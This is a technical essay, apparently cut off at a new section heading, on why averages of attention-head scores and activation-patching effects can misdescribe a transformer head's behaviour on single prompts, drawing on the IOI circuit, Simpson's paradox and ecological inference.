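# When averages over many prompts misdescribe what an attention head does on a single prompt

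## Attention heads and the averages used to describe them

An attention head is a small unit inside a transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), and an attention head moves information from some token positions to others. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use as a test bed, has 144 heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers, and larger models have thousands. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks, and much of their work is figuring out what individual heads do.

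Researchers usually describe an attention head by running the model on hundreds or thousands of prompts, computing a score for the head on each one, and reporting the mean. Such a per-head average (any score for one head averaged over prompts, token positions, or both) takes little compute and is easy to compare across heads. Researchers also tend to restate it as a present-tense claim, such as "this head copies names" or "that head attends to the previous token", which reads as if it held for any prompt. The question is when an average over many prompts justifies a claim about a single one.

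### What a head computes

The model keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) splits a head's work into two separable parts, one that sets which positions information moves from and one that sets what information moves.

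Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. The head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The attention pattern $A$ comes from comparing queries with keys, and the output comes from mixing values according to $A$:

$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j .$$

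The softmax turns raw match scores into positive weights that sum to one, so $A_{ij}$ is the share of the head's attention at position $i$ that goes to position $j$. The sum stops at $i$ because the model predicts text from left to right. The constant $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128, and the output matrix $W_O$ maps the mixed values back into the residual stream. Heads in one layer run in parallel, and each adds its own $h(x)_i$ to the stream. An unembedding matrix $W_U$ then turns the final vector into logits, the raw scores for every possible next token.

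The four matrices are fixed once training ends, but the head computes the pattern $A$ and the output $h(x)$ afresh on every prompt, from what earlier layers have put into the residual stream. A head therefore has a separate attention pattern for each prompt, and any single number for the head has to summarise these patterns.

### Scores taken from the attention pattern

The older family of per-head averages uses only $A$. All of its members have the same form:

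$$\bar{s}_h = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}}_{\text{over prompts}} \;\underbrace{\frac{1}{|P_n|}\sum_{i \in P_n}}_{\text{over positions}} s_h(x_n, i),$$

where $x_n$ is the $n$-th prompt, $P_n$ is the set of positions that count in it, and $s_h(x_n,i)$ is the score at one position. Most of the variety lies in the choice of $s_h$:

- The previous-token score uses $A_{i,i-1}$, the attention from each token to the one before it.
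- The duplicate-token score uses $A_{i,p(i)}$, where $p(i)$ is the place where the token at $i$ occurred earlier.
- The induction score uses $A_{i,p(i)+1}$, the attention to the token that came *after* that earlier occurrence. Induction heads complete repeated patterns: having met "A B", they raise the logit of "B" when "A" comes round again.
- Entropy uses $-\sum_j A_{ij}\log A_{ij}$. It is zero when all attention falls on one token, and at position $i$ it can reach at most $\log i$, so an average over positions mixes scores with different ceilings.

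The choice of prompts matters as much as the formula. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) use the standard prompts, 16 sequences of 128 random tokens, each repeated once. Random tokens have no meaning, so a high score has to come from the repetition. Chance level is $1/128$, about 0.008, and they count a head as an induction head above 0.3 and as a previous-token head above 0.5. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) compute the induction score on ordinary text instead. They warn that it detects only exact repeats and so misses heads that match on something looser, such as rhyme. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) changes the attention weights, multiplying each $A_{ij}$ by the length of the value vector $v_j$ and rescaling. This correction is sensible because a token with a tiny value vector adds almost nothing to the head's output, even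 when it gets heavy attention. But it also means that two papers can report different quantities as "attention scores".

A head's average attention doesn't show whether the model uses the information the head moves. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews studies from 2019 in which heads with high average attention could be removed with little loss in performance. Heads that attended strongly to neighbouring tokens were among the least important, while heads for rare words, which had lower average attention, were essential.

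### Scores from interventions

The second family measures effects on the output. Its main tool is activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, lay out as a procedure. Take two prompts, $x$ and $x'$, that differ in one respect, such as which names they contain. Run the model on $x'$ and save the head's output. Run it again on $x$, overwrite the head's output with the saved one, and see how far the answer moves. The usual yardstick is the logit difference, $LD$: the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. The per-prompt effect of head $h$ and its average are then

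$$e_h(x) = LD(x) - LD\big(x;\; h \leftarrow h(x')\big), \qquad \bar{e}_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e_h(x_n).$$

A positive effect means the head contributed to the right answer. Researchers commonly overwrite the head at every position at once, which gives one number per prompt, so the only average left is the one over prompts. If they instead patch one position at a time, each prompt gives one number per position, and the earlier formula applies with both sums. The effects of patching each position separately need not add up to the effect of patching them all at once.

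Patching can run in either direction. The version above, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising, puts activations from the altered prompt into a run on the original and tests whether the head is necessary for the answer. Denoising puts activations from the original prompt into a run on the altered one and tests whether the head is sufficient to restore the answer. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, noising one changes nothing because the other still works, while denoising either one restores the answer. If the model needs both heads, noising either one breaks the answer, and denoising only one doesn't restore it.

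Patching every head separately takes a model run per head per prompt. Attribution scores, which Heimersheim and Nanda mention as a fast approximation, replace the second run with a gradient:

$$\hat{e}_h(x) = \sum_i \big(h(x)_i - h(x')_i\big) \cdot \frac{\partial LD(x)}{\partial h(x)_i}.$$

Computing this estimate for all heads takes one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass in total. The estimate is accurate when the output changes almost linearly as the activation moves from $h(x)$ to $h(x')$, and less accurate otherwise.

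Cheaper still is the direct contribution to the logit difference. The final residual stream is a sum, so one can take a single head's term in it at the last position and project it onto the two answers:

$$d_h(x) = h(x)_{\text{last}} \cdot \big(W_U[\text{right}] - W_U[\text{wrong}]\big),$$

up to a rescaling by the model's final normalisation step. This number leaves out everything the head does by way of later heads. A head in an early layer can have a large patching effect and almost no direct contribution.

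The unit of measurement also affects the average, because it determines which prompts dominate. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a head that adds 2 to a logit may raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started. An average in probability therefore gives more weight to prompts where the model was close to undecided. The choice of unit can change a finding. In tests of factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) finds stronger effects at the last token of the subject when it measures probability than when it measures logit difference. (Those tests patched MLP layers rather than attention heads, but the arithmetic is the same.) *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses a third measure, the average fractional decrease in logit difference, which gives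 more weight to prompts where the difference was initially small.

### The IOI task and its circuit

Much of the evidence on single prompts comes from one task in one model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer, "Mary", is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). They generated prompts from 15 templates, in both name orders, with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 prompts, the correct name's logit exceeded the other name's by an average of 3.56, and it was higher on 99.3% of the prompts.

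Their explanation is a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections proposed to explain a behaviour. Its 26 heads together find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

| Role | Heads (layer.head) | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the position after it |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repeat |
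| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first and signal the repeat |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last position, attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from that name |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last position, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
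| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Supply the answer when the name movers are missing |

The labels are based largely on averages. On average, the name movers give "Mary" 0.59 of their attention, and the S-inhibition heads give the second "John" 0.51. To find the backup heads, Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then picked the eight heads whose direct effect after the removal exceeded a 2% cut-off, which they call arbitrary. These eight heads share a label but behave in several ways. Four behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names, one prefers "John", and one follows the second "John".

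Head 9.9 shows how much the scoring method can matter. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reports that patching it on 1,000 pairs of prompts gave a mean effect of 0.29 by noising and 2.58 by denoising. The results differ because the head's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing.

To test a circuit as a whole, researchers replace everything outside it and measure how much of the full model's behaviour survives. This is its faithfulness. Wang and colleagues replaced each outside activation with its mean over sentences that have the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no name repeats. With $F(M)$ for the average logit difference of the full model and $F(C)$ for that of the circuit, they report

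$$|F(M) - F(C)| = 0.46,$$

or 13% of 3.56, and so say that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. The averaging happens before the subtraction, which means that a circuit could overshoot on some prompts, undershoot on others and still score well. The authors had their own reasons not to lean on this number alone. A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came even closer to the full model on average, with a gap of 0.1, but did worse when they knocked out parts of both and compared what was left.

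The score also depends on which activations are used as replacements. Vaidvanathan and colleagues kept the same 26 heads but patched the other heads, at all positions, with activations from individual altered prompts instead of the means that Wang and colleagues had used. The average logit difference then fell by 1.44, about three times as much as in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

### From an average to a single prompt

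Averages are useful for screening. Nobody can study thousands of heads by hand, and Luger and colleagues start their investigations from a scatter plot of per-head scores because heads with extreme scores often do something interpretable. Fittschen and colleagues offer a stronger check. They used the random-token scores to pick two previous-token heads and four induction heads from a model already trained on English text, then copied those six heads and the first layer into an otherwise random model. After further training, the new model showed 79% of the benefit of copying the whole trained network. Six random heads from the same layers, copied with the same first layer, gave 37%. The heads chosen by score therefore mattered, at least for prediction quality averaged over a lot of text.

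Averages are also good for predicting totals. If the mean effect of removing a head is $\bar{e}_h$, the expected total effect on $M$ new prompts from the same distribution is $M\bar{e}_h$. This holds however the individual effects are spread and whatever the head is doing. But it does require the same distribution, and Heimersheim and Nanda say explicitly that patching results don't support claims about behaviour outside the prompts used. Even a small change to the prompts can have a large effect. When Wang and colleagues added one sentence mentioning "Mary" again to the IOI prompts, the model's average logit difference dropped from 3.55 to 1.23.

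The model preferred the wrong name on 23% of these prompts, but that second figure is still well above zero, so someone who saw only the average would conclude that the model gets them right.

Writers often make the same mistake with heads, confusing the claim that a head matters on average ($\bar{e}_h$ is clearly different from zero) with the claim that it matters on most prompts ($e_h(x)$ exceeds some worthwhile size on more than half of them). Neither claim implies the other. A few prompts with very large effects, the same pattern that produces dilution, can make the average clearly nonzero even when the head does little on most prompts. A few large negative effects can also cancel many modest positive ones, leaving the average near zero even though the head matters on most prompts.

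The third claim is that the head does the same thing on every prompt. This is a claim about mechanism, the sequence of steps by which the model gets from input to output, and effect sizes are only indirect evidence about it. A head might copy whatever name it attends to on every prompt but matter on few of them, because other heads have usually already determined the answer. Or it might help on every prompt, but in different ways.

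The induction heads in the IOI circuit come close to that last case. On repeated random tokens, heads 5.5 and 6.9 have some of the highest induction scores in GPT-2 small, and they raise the logit of the token they attend to, as expected of induction heads. On IOI prompts they show the same attention pattern, attending from the second "John" to the token after the first. But on these prompts, later heads use the position information they provide. Wang and colleagues patched the combined output of the induction and duplicate-token heads. Altering the position signal produced at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads directly, while changing the names and keeping their positions produced less than 8%. A high induction score accurately describes these heads in both settings, but it would have led a reader to expect copying in both.

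Each claim needs different evidence. A mean with its standard error is enough for the first. The second needs the individual values of $e_h(x)$, which a researcher must already compute to get the mean. The third needs an examination of the intermediate steps on particular prompts.

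## What an average can and cannot tell about single prompts

Suppose a head changes the logit difference by +2 on half the prompts and by −2 on the other half. Its average effect is 0. A researcher who patched the head on 1,000 prompts would get a standard error of about 0.06, and could say with some confidence that the head doesn't change the average logit difference. That would be correct, even though the head shifts the logit difference by 2 on every prompt, because the positive and negative effects cancel in the average. Averaging over more prompts wouldn't reveal these effects. It would only narrow the confidence interval around zero.

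Dilution also produces a small average, but from a large effect on few prompts. A head with an effect of +5 on 1% of prompts and 0 on the rest averages 0.05. Here are three imaginary heads with that same average:

| Head | Per-prompt effects | Mean | Mean absolute effect | Standard deviation | Prompts with an effect above 1 in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | +0.05 on every prompt | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0% |
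| Diluted | +5 on 1%, 0 on the rest | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1% |
| Cancelling | +2 on 51.25%, −2 on 48.75% | 0.05 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 100% |

The mean absolute effect (the average size of the effects, ignoring their signs) separates the cancelling head from the other two, but it doesn't separate the diluted head from the steady one. To tell those two apart, a researcher needs the standard deviation, the largest values, or a histogram.

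Sample size matters more for dilution than for cancellation. A random sample of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of containing none of the prompts on which the diluted head acts, in which case the head would look completely inert. With 1,000 prompts, the average is about three standard errors above zero, so it would be statistically significant even though the head does nothing on 99% of prompts.

Averaging over positions also dilutes behavior that occurs at only a few of them. A head that gives all its attention to the previous token at one position in 128, and none to it at the others, has an average previous-token score of 0.008, far below Fittschen and colleagues' cut-off of 0.5 for a previous-token head.

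A mean and a standard deviation together do put a floor under the share of prompts on which a head helps. If the mean $m$ is positive and the standard deviation is $s$, the one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality gives

$$\text{share of prompts with } e_h(x) > 0 \;\ge\; \frac{m^2}{m^2+s^2},$$

whatever the shape of the distribution. With $m = s = 0.5$, the head helps on at least half the prompts. For the diluted head the floor is 1%, which is exactly right. For the cancelling head it is 0.06%, far below the true 51.25%, so the inequality is informative only when the mean is large compared with the spread. (Where a paper gives only a standard error, multiplying it by $\sqrt{N}$ recovers $s$.)

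A large mean absolute effect can come from noise rather than opposing mechanisms, because the effect measured on each prompt depends partly on which altered prompt supplied the replacement activation. If a head's true effect were 0 on every prompt and the choice of replacement added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, the mean absolute effect would still be about 0.8. Patching each prompt with several replacements and averaging the effects before taking absolute values removes most of this noise. Distinguishing two real groups of prompts from one wide spread requires a further statistical test.

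### Simpson's paradox

Cancellation and dilution hide effects. A pooled comparison can also show the opposite of what happens in every group, which is Simpson's paradox.

*Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, by the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013), traces the idea to Karl Pearson and colleagues in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903, who reported associations that disappear when the data are pooled. The phenomenon is named after Edward Simpson, who described it in a 1951 paper, though in his medical example the association also disappears rather than reverses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) reproduces his numbers. Of 40 treated patients 20 recovered, and of 12 untreated patients 6 did, so both rates are 50%. Yet treatment was associated with a higher recovery rate among both men (8 of 13 treated against 4 of 7 untreated) and women (12 of 27 against 2 of 5).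 Men recovered more often than women with or without treatment, and they made up 7 of the 12 untreated patients but only 13 of the 40 treated ones. The larger share of men raised the untreated group's overall recovery rate by just enough to offset the benefit of the treatment.

The best-known real case is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The university accepted 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants, according to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*. Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and J. W. O'Connell looked for the departments responsible and couldn't detect a bias towards men in any of them. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* has the figures for the six largest departments:

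| Department | Men applying | Women applying | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 1,835 | 45% | 30% |

Just over half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. A follow-up page from the University of Pennsylvania weights each department by its share of all applicants, for both sexes, and the average admission rates become 39% for men and 43% for women. The arithmetic is the same as in Simpson's paradox, but this is not a strict case, because departments C and E admitted men at slightly higher rates and the paradox requires the difference to be in the same direction in every group.

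A head may attend strongly to the correct name on some prompts and weakly on others. A researcher might run the model on 200 prompts, half easy and half hard, and record how often it answers correctly.

| | High attention | Low attention |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompts | 19 of 20 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Hard prompts | 24 of 80 (30%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| All prompts | 43 of 100 (43%) | 76 of 100 (76%) |

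High attention goes with better answers on easy prompts and on hard ones. In the pooled row it goes with much worse answers, and someone who saw only that row might well conclude that the head does harm. The reason is that a pooled accuracy is a weighted average,

$$P(\text{right}\mid a) = \sum_g P(\text{right}\mid a, g)\,P(g \mid a),$$

where $a$ is the level of attention and $g$ the group of prompts. The weights $P(g\mid a)$ change with $a$: hard prompts make up 80% of the high-attention cases and 20% of the low-attention ones. One can split the pooled gap of −33 percentage points into +7.5 points from the differences within groups and −40.5 from the difference in mix.

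The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations in which full reversals turned up in at most about 3% of randomly generated tables. This suggests that reversals are rare in practice only if real tables resemble random ones. A head that becomes active mainly when the other heads have not determined the answer would routinely produce the pattern above.

### Which row to believe

Pearl shows that the split table isn't always the right one to use. Different causal structures can generate identical tables, so you can't choose between tables from the numbers alone. The right choice depends on how the grouping variable came about.

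A prompt's difficulty is fixed before the head runs, and it influences both the attention and the answer. It is therefore a confounder, and the researcher should split the prompts by it. The general rule, Pearl's back-door criterion, is that the grouping variable must not be an effect of the supposed cause and must block every path between the cause and the outcome that begins with an arrow into the cause.

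Grouping prompts by a variable that the head itself influences can hide the head's effect. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend. If a researcher sorted prompts by the name movers' attention and then looked for the S-inhibition heads' influence within each group, they would find little, because the grouping holds fixed what those heads change. The name movers' attention is a mediator, and when prompts are grouped by a mediator, the pooled data are a better guide to the head's total effect than the data within each group.

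Keeping only the prompts that the model answers correctly can also create a correlation between two heads that are unrelated across all prompts. If either head can produce the right answer, then among the remaining prompts, weak activity in one implies strong activity in the other. Pearl gives the example of two independent coin flips, which become dependent once you learn that at least one landed tails.

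The Berkeley case is awkward on this reading because department is plausibly a mediator, since an applicant's sex may influence where they apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still defends splitting by department, because the question about discrimination concerns the direct path from sex to admission, not the total effect. For an attention head, the same choice is between measuring its direct contribution to the logit difference and its total patching effect, and a grouping that is right for one can be wrong for the other.

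Even after a sensible split, a further split may reverse the result. Pearl describes a hypothetical study in which students who smoke get higher grades than nonsmokers overall, lower grades than nonsmokers of the same age, and higher grades than nonsmokers of the same age whose parents have similar incomes. Similarly, a researcher who has split prompts by difficulty could find that splitting them again by length reverses the result.

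### Why paired patching can't reverse a shared sign

Activation patching avoids much of this trouble by design. The researcher doesn't wait for the head to be active on some prompts and inactive on others, but runs every prompt both ways, once intact and once patched. Each group of prompts therefore has the same weight in both conditions. If group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the prompts and has a mean effect $\bar e_{h,g}$, then

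$$\bar e_h = \sum_g p_g\, \bar e_{h,g}.$$

The weights are positive and sum to one, so the overall average lies between the smallest and the largest group average. If the head helps on average in every group, it helps on average overall. This holds for any grouping that depends only on the prompts, including groupings nobody has thought of, so it is a much stronger guarantee than splitting by known confounders.

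More generally, an action that raises the probability of an event in every subpopulation must raise it in the whole population, provided the action doesn't change the relative sizes of the subpopulations (Pearl, 2016, *The Sure-Thing Principle*).

If the researcher could force attention to be high on all 200 easy and hard prompts, then low on all of them, and the accuracies in the table carried over, accuracy would be 62.5% with high attention and 55% with low attention. The difference would have the same sign as in each group. But the accuracies may not carry over. A head's attention may be high on a prompt because of features that also make the attention useful there, and forcing it up on other prompts may do nothing.

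Effects of opposite sign can cancel even in a paired average. If the mean effect is +2 on easy prompts and −2 on equally many hard ones, the paired average is 0. Without further information, a positive average implies only that the effect is positive on at least one prompt. For example, a head with an effect of +5 on 30% of prompts and −1 on the other 70% has an average effect of +0.8, even though it makes the answer worse on most prompts.

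The condition about group sizes is easy to violate by accident. Pearl illustrates it with a joke attributed to the comedian Will Rogers, that when people left Oklahoma for California they raised the average intelligence of both states. Something similar can happen if a researcher groups prompts by the model's confidence and re-sorts them for each run. For example, three prompts might have logit differences of 1, 5 and 9, with the model counted as confident above 4.5. If patching a head lowers the 5 to 4 and leaves the others unchanged, the middle prompt moves to the less confident group and both group averages rise, from 1 to 2.5 and from 7 to 9.

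- Before patching, the unconfident group averages 1 and the confident group averages 7.
- After patching, the unconfident group averages 2.5 and the confident group averages 9.

Both group averages went up, although no prompt improved and the overall mean fell from 5 to 4.67. Sorting the prompts into groups once, by their text or by the unpatched run, prevents this.

### Where reversals return

The guarantee covers averages of paired differences. Researchers often compute other quantities from the same experiments, and the guarantee does not cover some of them.

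To test whether a head matters more where it attends more, a researcher might plot each prompt's patching effect against its attention weight. The researcher intervenes to measure the effects but doesn't set the attention weights, so the comparison is observational. Suppose two easy prompts have attention weights of 0.1 and 0.3 and effects of 2.0 and 2.2, and two hard prompts have weights of 0.7 and 0.9 and effects of 0.5 and 0.7. Within each pair, the effect rises with attention, with a slope of +1, but a line fitted to all four points has a slope of −2.15. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar example in which coffee slightly lowers each person's test score, but people who drink more coffee score higher because more educated people tend to both drink more coffee and score higher.

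Pairing preserves the direction of an odds ratio but not its size. Suppose patching a head cuts accuracy from 90% to 50% on one group of prompts and from 50% to 10% on another group of equal size. The odds of a right answer fall by a factor of 9 in both groups. Pooled, accuracy falls from 70% to 30%, and the odds fall by a factor of only 5.4. So a pooled odds ratio can lie outside the range of the group values even in a balanced experiment. Computing log-odds from pooled accuracies has this flaw, but averaging the logit differences prompt by prompt, as patching studies usually do, doesn't.

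**Ratios.** Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training*, compare two ways of averaging a ratio $A_i/B_i$ over samples: dividing the sum of the $A_i$ by the sum of the $B_i$, or computing each ratio first and then averaging. They point out two cases in which the results always agree, when every $B_i$ is the same or when every ratio is. Otherwise they can differ a lot. Imagine two circuits tested on two prompts where the full model's logit differences are 8 and 1:

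| | Recovered on prompt 1 | Recovered on prompt 2 | Ratio of sums | Mean of ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit A | 7.2 of 8 (90%) | 0.2 of 1 (20%) | 82% | 55% |
| Circuit B | 5.6 of 8 (70%) | 0.9 of 1 (90%) | 72% | 80% |

The 87% faithfulness Wang and colleagues reported for the IOI circuit is a ratio of averages, which equals a ratio of sums. Circuit A does better here on that measure, but circuit B does better on the mean of ratios. If one circuit did better on both prompts, it would do better on both measures, because the denominators are the same for both circuits.

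That protection disappears when the denominators change between conditions. *Explaining the "Why"* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an online service with two data centres. From one minute to the next, successful requests at the first go from 40 of 50 to 45 of 50, and at the second from 10 of 20 to 55 of 100. Both success rates rise, but the overall rate falls from 71% to 67% because the weaker centre now handles five times as many requests. The same can happen in a patching experiment, even with paired prompts, if the positions counted differ between conditions. Suppose the measure is the share of a later head's active positions at which it attends to the right name. Patching an earlier head could raise that share on both easy and hard prompts, yet lower it overall by making the later head active at many more positions in the hard ones.

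Two averages of a head's effect over different prompt sets weight groups of prompts differently, even if each comes from a careful paired experiment. Suppose fine-tuning reduces a head's effect from 3.0 to 2.5 on prompts with names and from 1.0 to 0.8 on all others. If 20% of the prompts in the original test had names and 60% in the new one do, the average still rises from 1.40 to 1.82. As in the Berkeley calculation, the fix is to use the same group weights for both averages. This requires the average for each group, which many publications leave out.

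### Working back from group totals

Researchers sometimes have only totals but want to know about the individual cases behind them. Political scientists have long had this problem because ballots are secret and only precinct results are published. Inferring how individual cases behave from group data is called ecological inference.

The usual warning against inferring individual behavior from group data comes from the sociologist William Robinson. Gnaldi, Tomaselli and Forcina (2015), in *Ecological fallacy and covariates*, recount that Robinson used US census data in 1950 to show that the correlation between race and illiteracy across states differed sharply from the correlation across people. He argued that sociologists should give up such inferences altogether. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, give an example from the 1968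 presidential election. In North Carolina, the segregationist candidate George Wallace did best in counties with larger Black populations because white voters supported him more strongly there. In a survey, only 0.3% of Black respondents who had voted in the former Confederate states reported voting for him.

The same problem comes up with heads if a paper reports only how often a head is active and how often the model is right. Let $X$ be the share of prompts on which the head is active and $Y$ the model's accuracy. Write $b_1$ for the accuracy on prompts where the head is active and $b_0$ for the accuracy where it isn't. Then

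$$Y = X\,b_1 + (1-X)\,b_0 .$$

This is one equation with two unknowns, so $X$ and $Y$ alone generally can't fix $b_1$. They do limit it. Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis worked out the limits in 1953:

$$\max\!\left(0,\; \frac{Y-(1-X)}{X}\right) \;\le\; b_1 \;\le\; \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{Y}{X}\right).$$

If the head is active on 60 of 100 prompts and the model is right on 70 of the 100, at most 40 of the right answers can come from the inactive prompts. At least 30 must then come from the active prompts, so $b_1$, the model's accuracy when the head is active, is at least 30/60, or 0.5. It can be as high as 1, because the model could be right on all 60 active prompts. The accuracy when the head is inactive, $b_0$, would be 1 if $b_1$ were 0.5, and 0.25 if $b_1$ were 1. The difference $b_1 - b_0$ could therefore be anything from −0.5 to +0.75, so the totals don't show whether the model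 does better or worse when the head is active.

Reporting the same totals for subgroups can help a good deal. Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone Ecological Inference*, give the general formula, which computes the extreme counts in each group and then adds them up. Split the prompts into two groups of equal size:

| | Head active | Model right | Fewest right answers possible among active prompts, per 100 |
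|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 90% | 95% | 85 of 90 |
| Group 2 | 30% | 45% | 0 of 30 |
| Together | 60% | 70% | 85 of 120 |

The lower limit on $b_1$ rises from 0.5 to 85/120, about 0.71, and the upper limit stays at 1. At the lower limit, the inactive prompts have 55 right answers out of 80, or 0.69. So the difference now lies between +0.02 and +0.75, and the model must be more accurate when the head is active. This is still only an association and doesn't show that the head's activity causes the higher accuracy. Almost all of the improvement in the limits comes from group 1, where the head is nearly always active and the totals allow only a narrow range of values. If every group contained a single prompt, the lower and upper limits would be equal.

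Elzayn and colleagues note that these limits are often too wide to be useful. Getting a single number requires an assumption. Leo Goodman's regression, also from 1953, fits a straight line to $Y$ against $X$ across groups and uses its height at $X = 1$ as the estimate. This works if $b_1$ and $b_0$ don't vary systematically with $X$. In the example above, the line through the two groups reaches 1.03 at $X = 1$. An accuracy of 103% is impossible, so the accuracies must differ between the groups. Kuriwaki and McCartan got a similar result from a Wisconsin congressional race, where the fitted line implied that 102% of Donald Trump's voters had backed the Republican candidate for the House.

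Gnaldi and colleagues give an example in which Goodman's line produces a wrong answer that isn't impossible, so nothing warns of the error. From one polling station to another, the share of men rises from 20% to 60% and turnout falls from 70% to 40%. Goodman's line puts turnout at 10% for men and 85% for women. In fact, men voted at higher rates than women at both stations, 75% against 69% at the first and 50% against 25% at the second. They explain that the totals can't expose the mistake because a fitted regression line leaves residuals uncorrelated with the share of men whether or not the assumption behind the line is true.

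In 1997 the political scientist Gary King published *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, which combined Goodman's regression with the Duncan–Davis limits. King treats each group's pair $(b_1, b_0)$ as a draw from a bell-shaped distribution cut off at 0 and 1, which rules out impossible estimates. David Freedman and colleagues applied the method to data where they knew the individual answers. According to Gnaldi and colleagues, Freedman's group found that the method gave essentially the same estimates as Goodman's regression and that both were far from the truth. A later study by Baodong Liu was more favorable to an extended version that uses other information about each group. Kuriwaki and McCartan prove that King's basic model needs the same assumption as Goodman's. The cut-off makes the estimates more precise when the assumption holds but doesn't correct them when it fails.

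North Carolina's voter file, which lists race and party for 5.1 million people, provided another test. The true gap between Black and white voters in Democratic registration is 54 percentage points. King's model estimated it at 72 points from precinct totals alone. A newer method that accounts for income, education, age and distance to a city reduced the error by 6 points.

More recent work mostly aims to narrow the limits using weak assumptions. Jiang, King and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification*, let each group's rates vary linearly with composition and tested the approach on 459 datasets with known answers. In the datasets that met their conditions, the intervals shrank by about 45% on average and still contained the truth more than 97% of the time. Elzayn and colleagues assume only the direction of certain differences. In their study of Covid-19 vaccination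 by political party, this narrowed the interval for the gap between the parties by about 67%, enough to rule out a gap of zero. But *Partial Identification of Individual-Level Parameters Using Aggregate Data in a Nonparametric Model* (2024) finds that requiring outcomes to move steadily in one direction narrowed its bounds only slightly.

The extension of the Duncan–Davis limits most relevant to attention heads may be in *A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026), which generalises them from yes-or-no variables to any quantity between 0 and 1. Attention weights are such quantities, so the limits apply to them directly, without the information lost by calling a head "active" above some cut-off.

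### A model can be rerun

All these methods exist because a pollster can't see individual ballots. The underlying difficulty is what Kuriwaki and McCartan, following the statistical literature, call the fundamental problem of causal inference. A patient either takes the drug or doesn't, and nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient otherwise. So medical trials estimate averages over many patients, and the effect on any one of them has to be inferred.

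A researcher can run a language model with fixed weights twice on the same prompt from exactly the same starting conditions, once with the head's original activation and once with a replacement, and observe both outcomes. The effect on that prompt depends on the replacement activation, but the researcher can try different replacements and record the result of each.

There is little reason to discard the individual values. For GPT-2 small, the effects of all 144 heads on 1,000 prompts are 144,000 numbers, which take up about a megabyte.

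Readers need to infer from aggregates only when nothing else was kept or published. The prompts may be private conversations, the developer may not release the model's weights, or an old paper may report only a mean. A reader can then compute the limits, which hold without further assumptions as long as the totals are accurate. Anyone who wants a single estimate has to assume something about how the groups differ, and *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) recommends routinely checking how far the estimate would move if that assumption were wrong. A developer who can't release individual prompts can still publish separate totals for many small groups, ideally ones in which the head is nearly always active or nearly always inactive, since those narrow the limits most.

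## What heads attend to across ordinary text

A researcher can read a head's attention weights without intervening on the model. The weights have one row for each position the head attends from, and classifying each row shows how often a label such as "previous-token head" fits.

### Five million rows from one head

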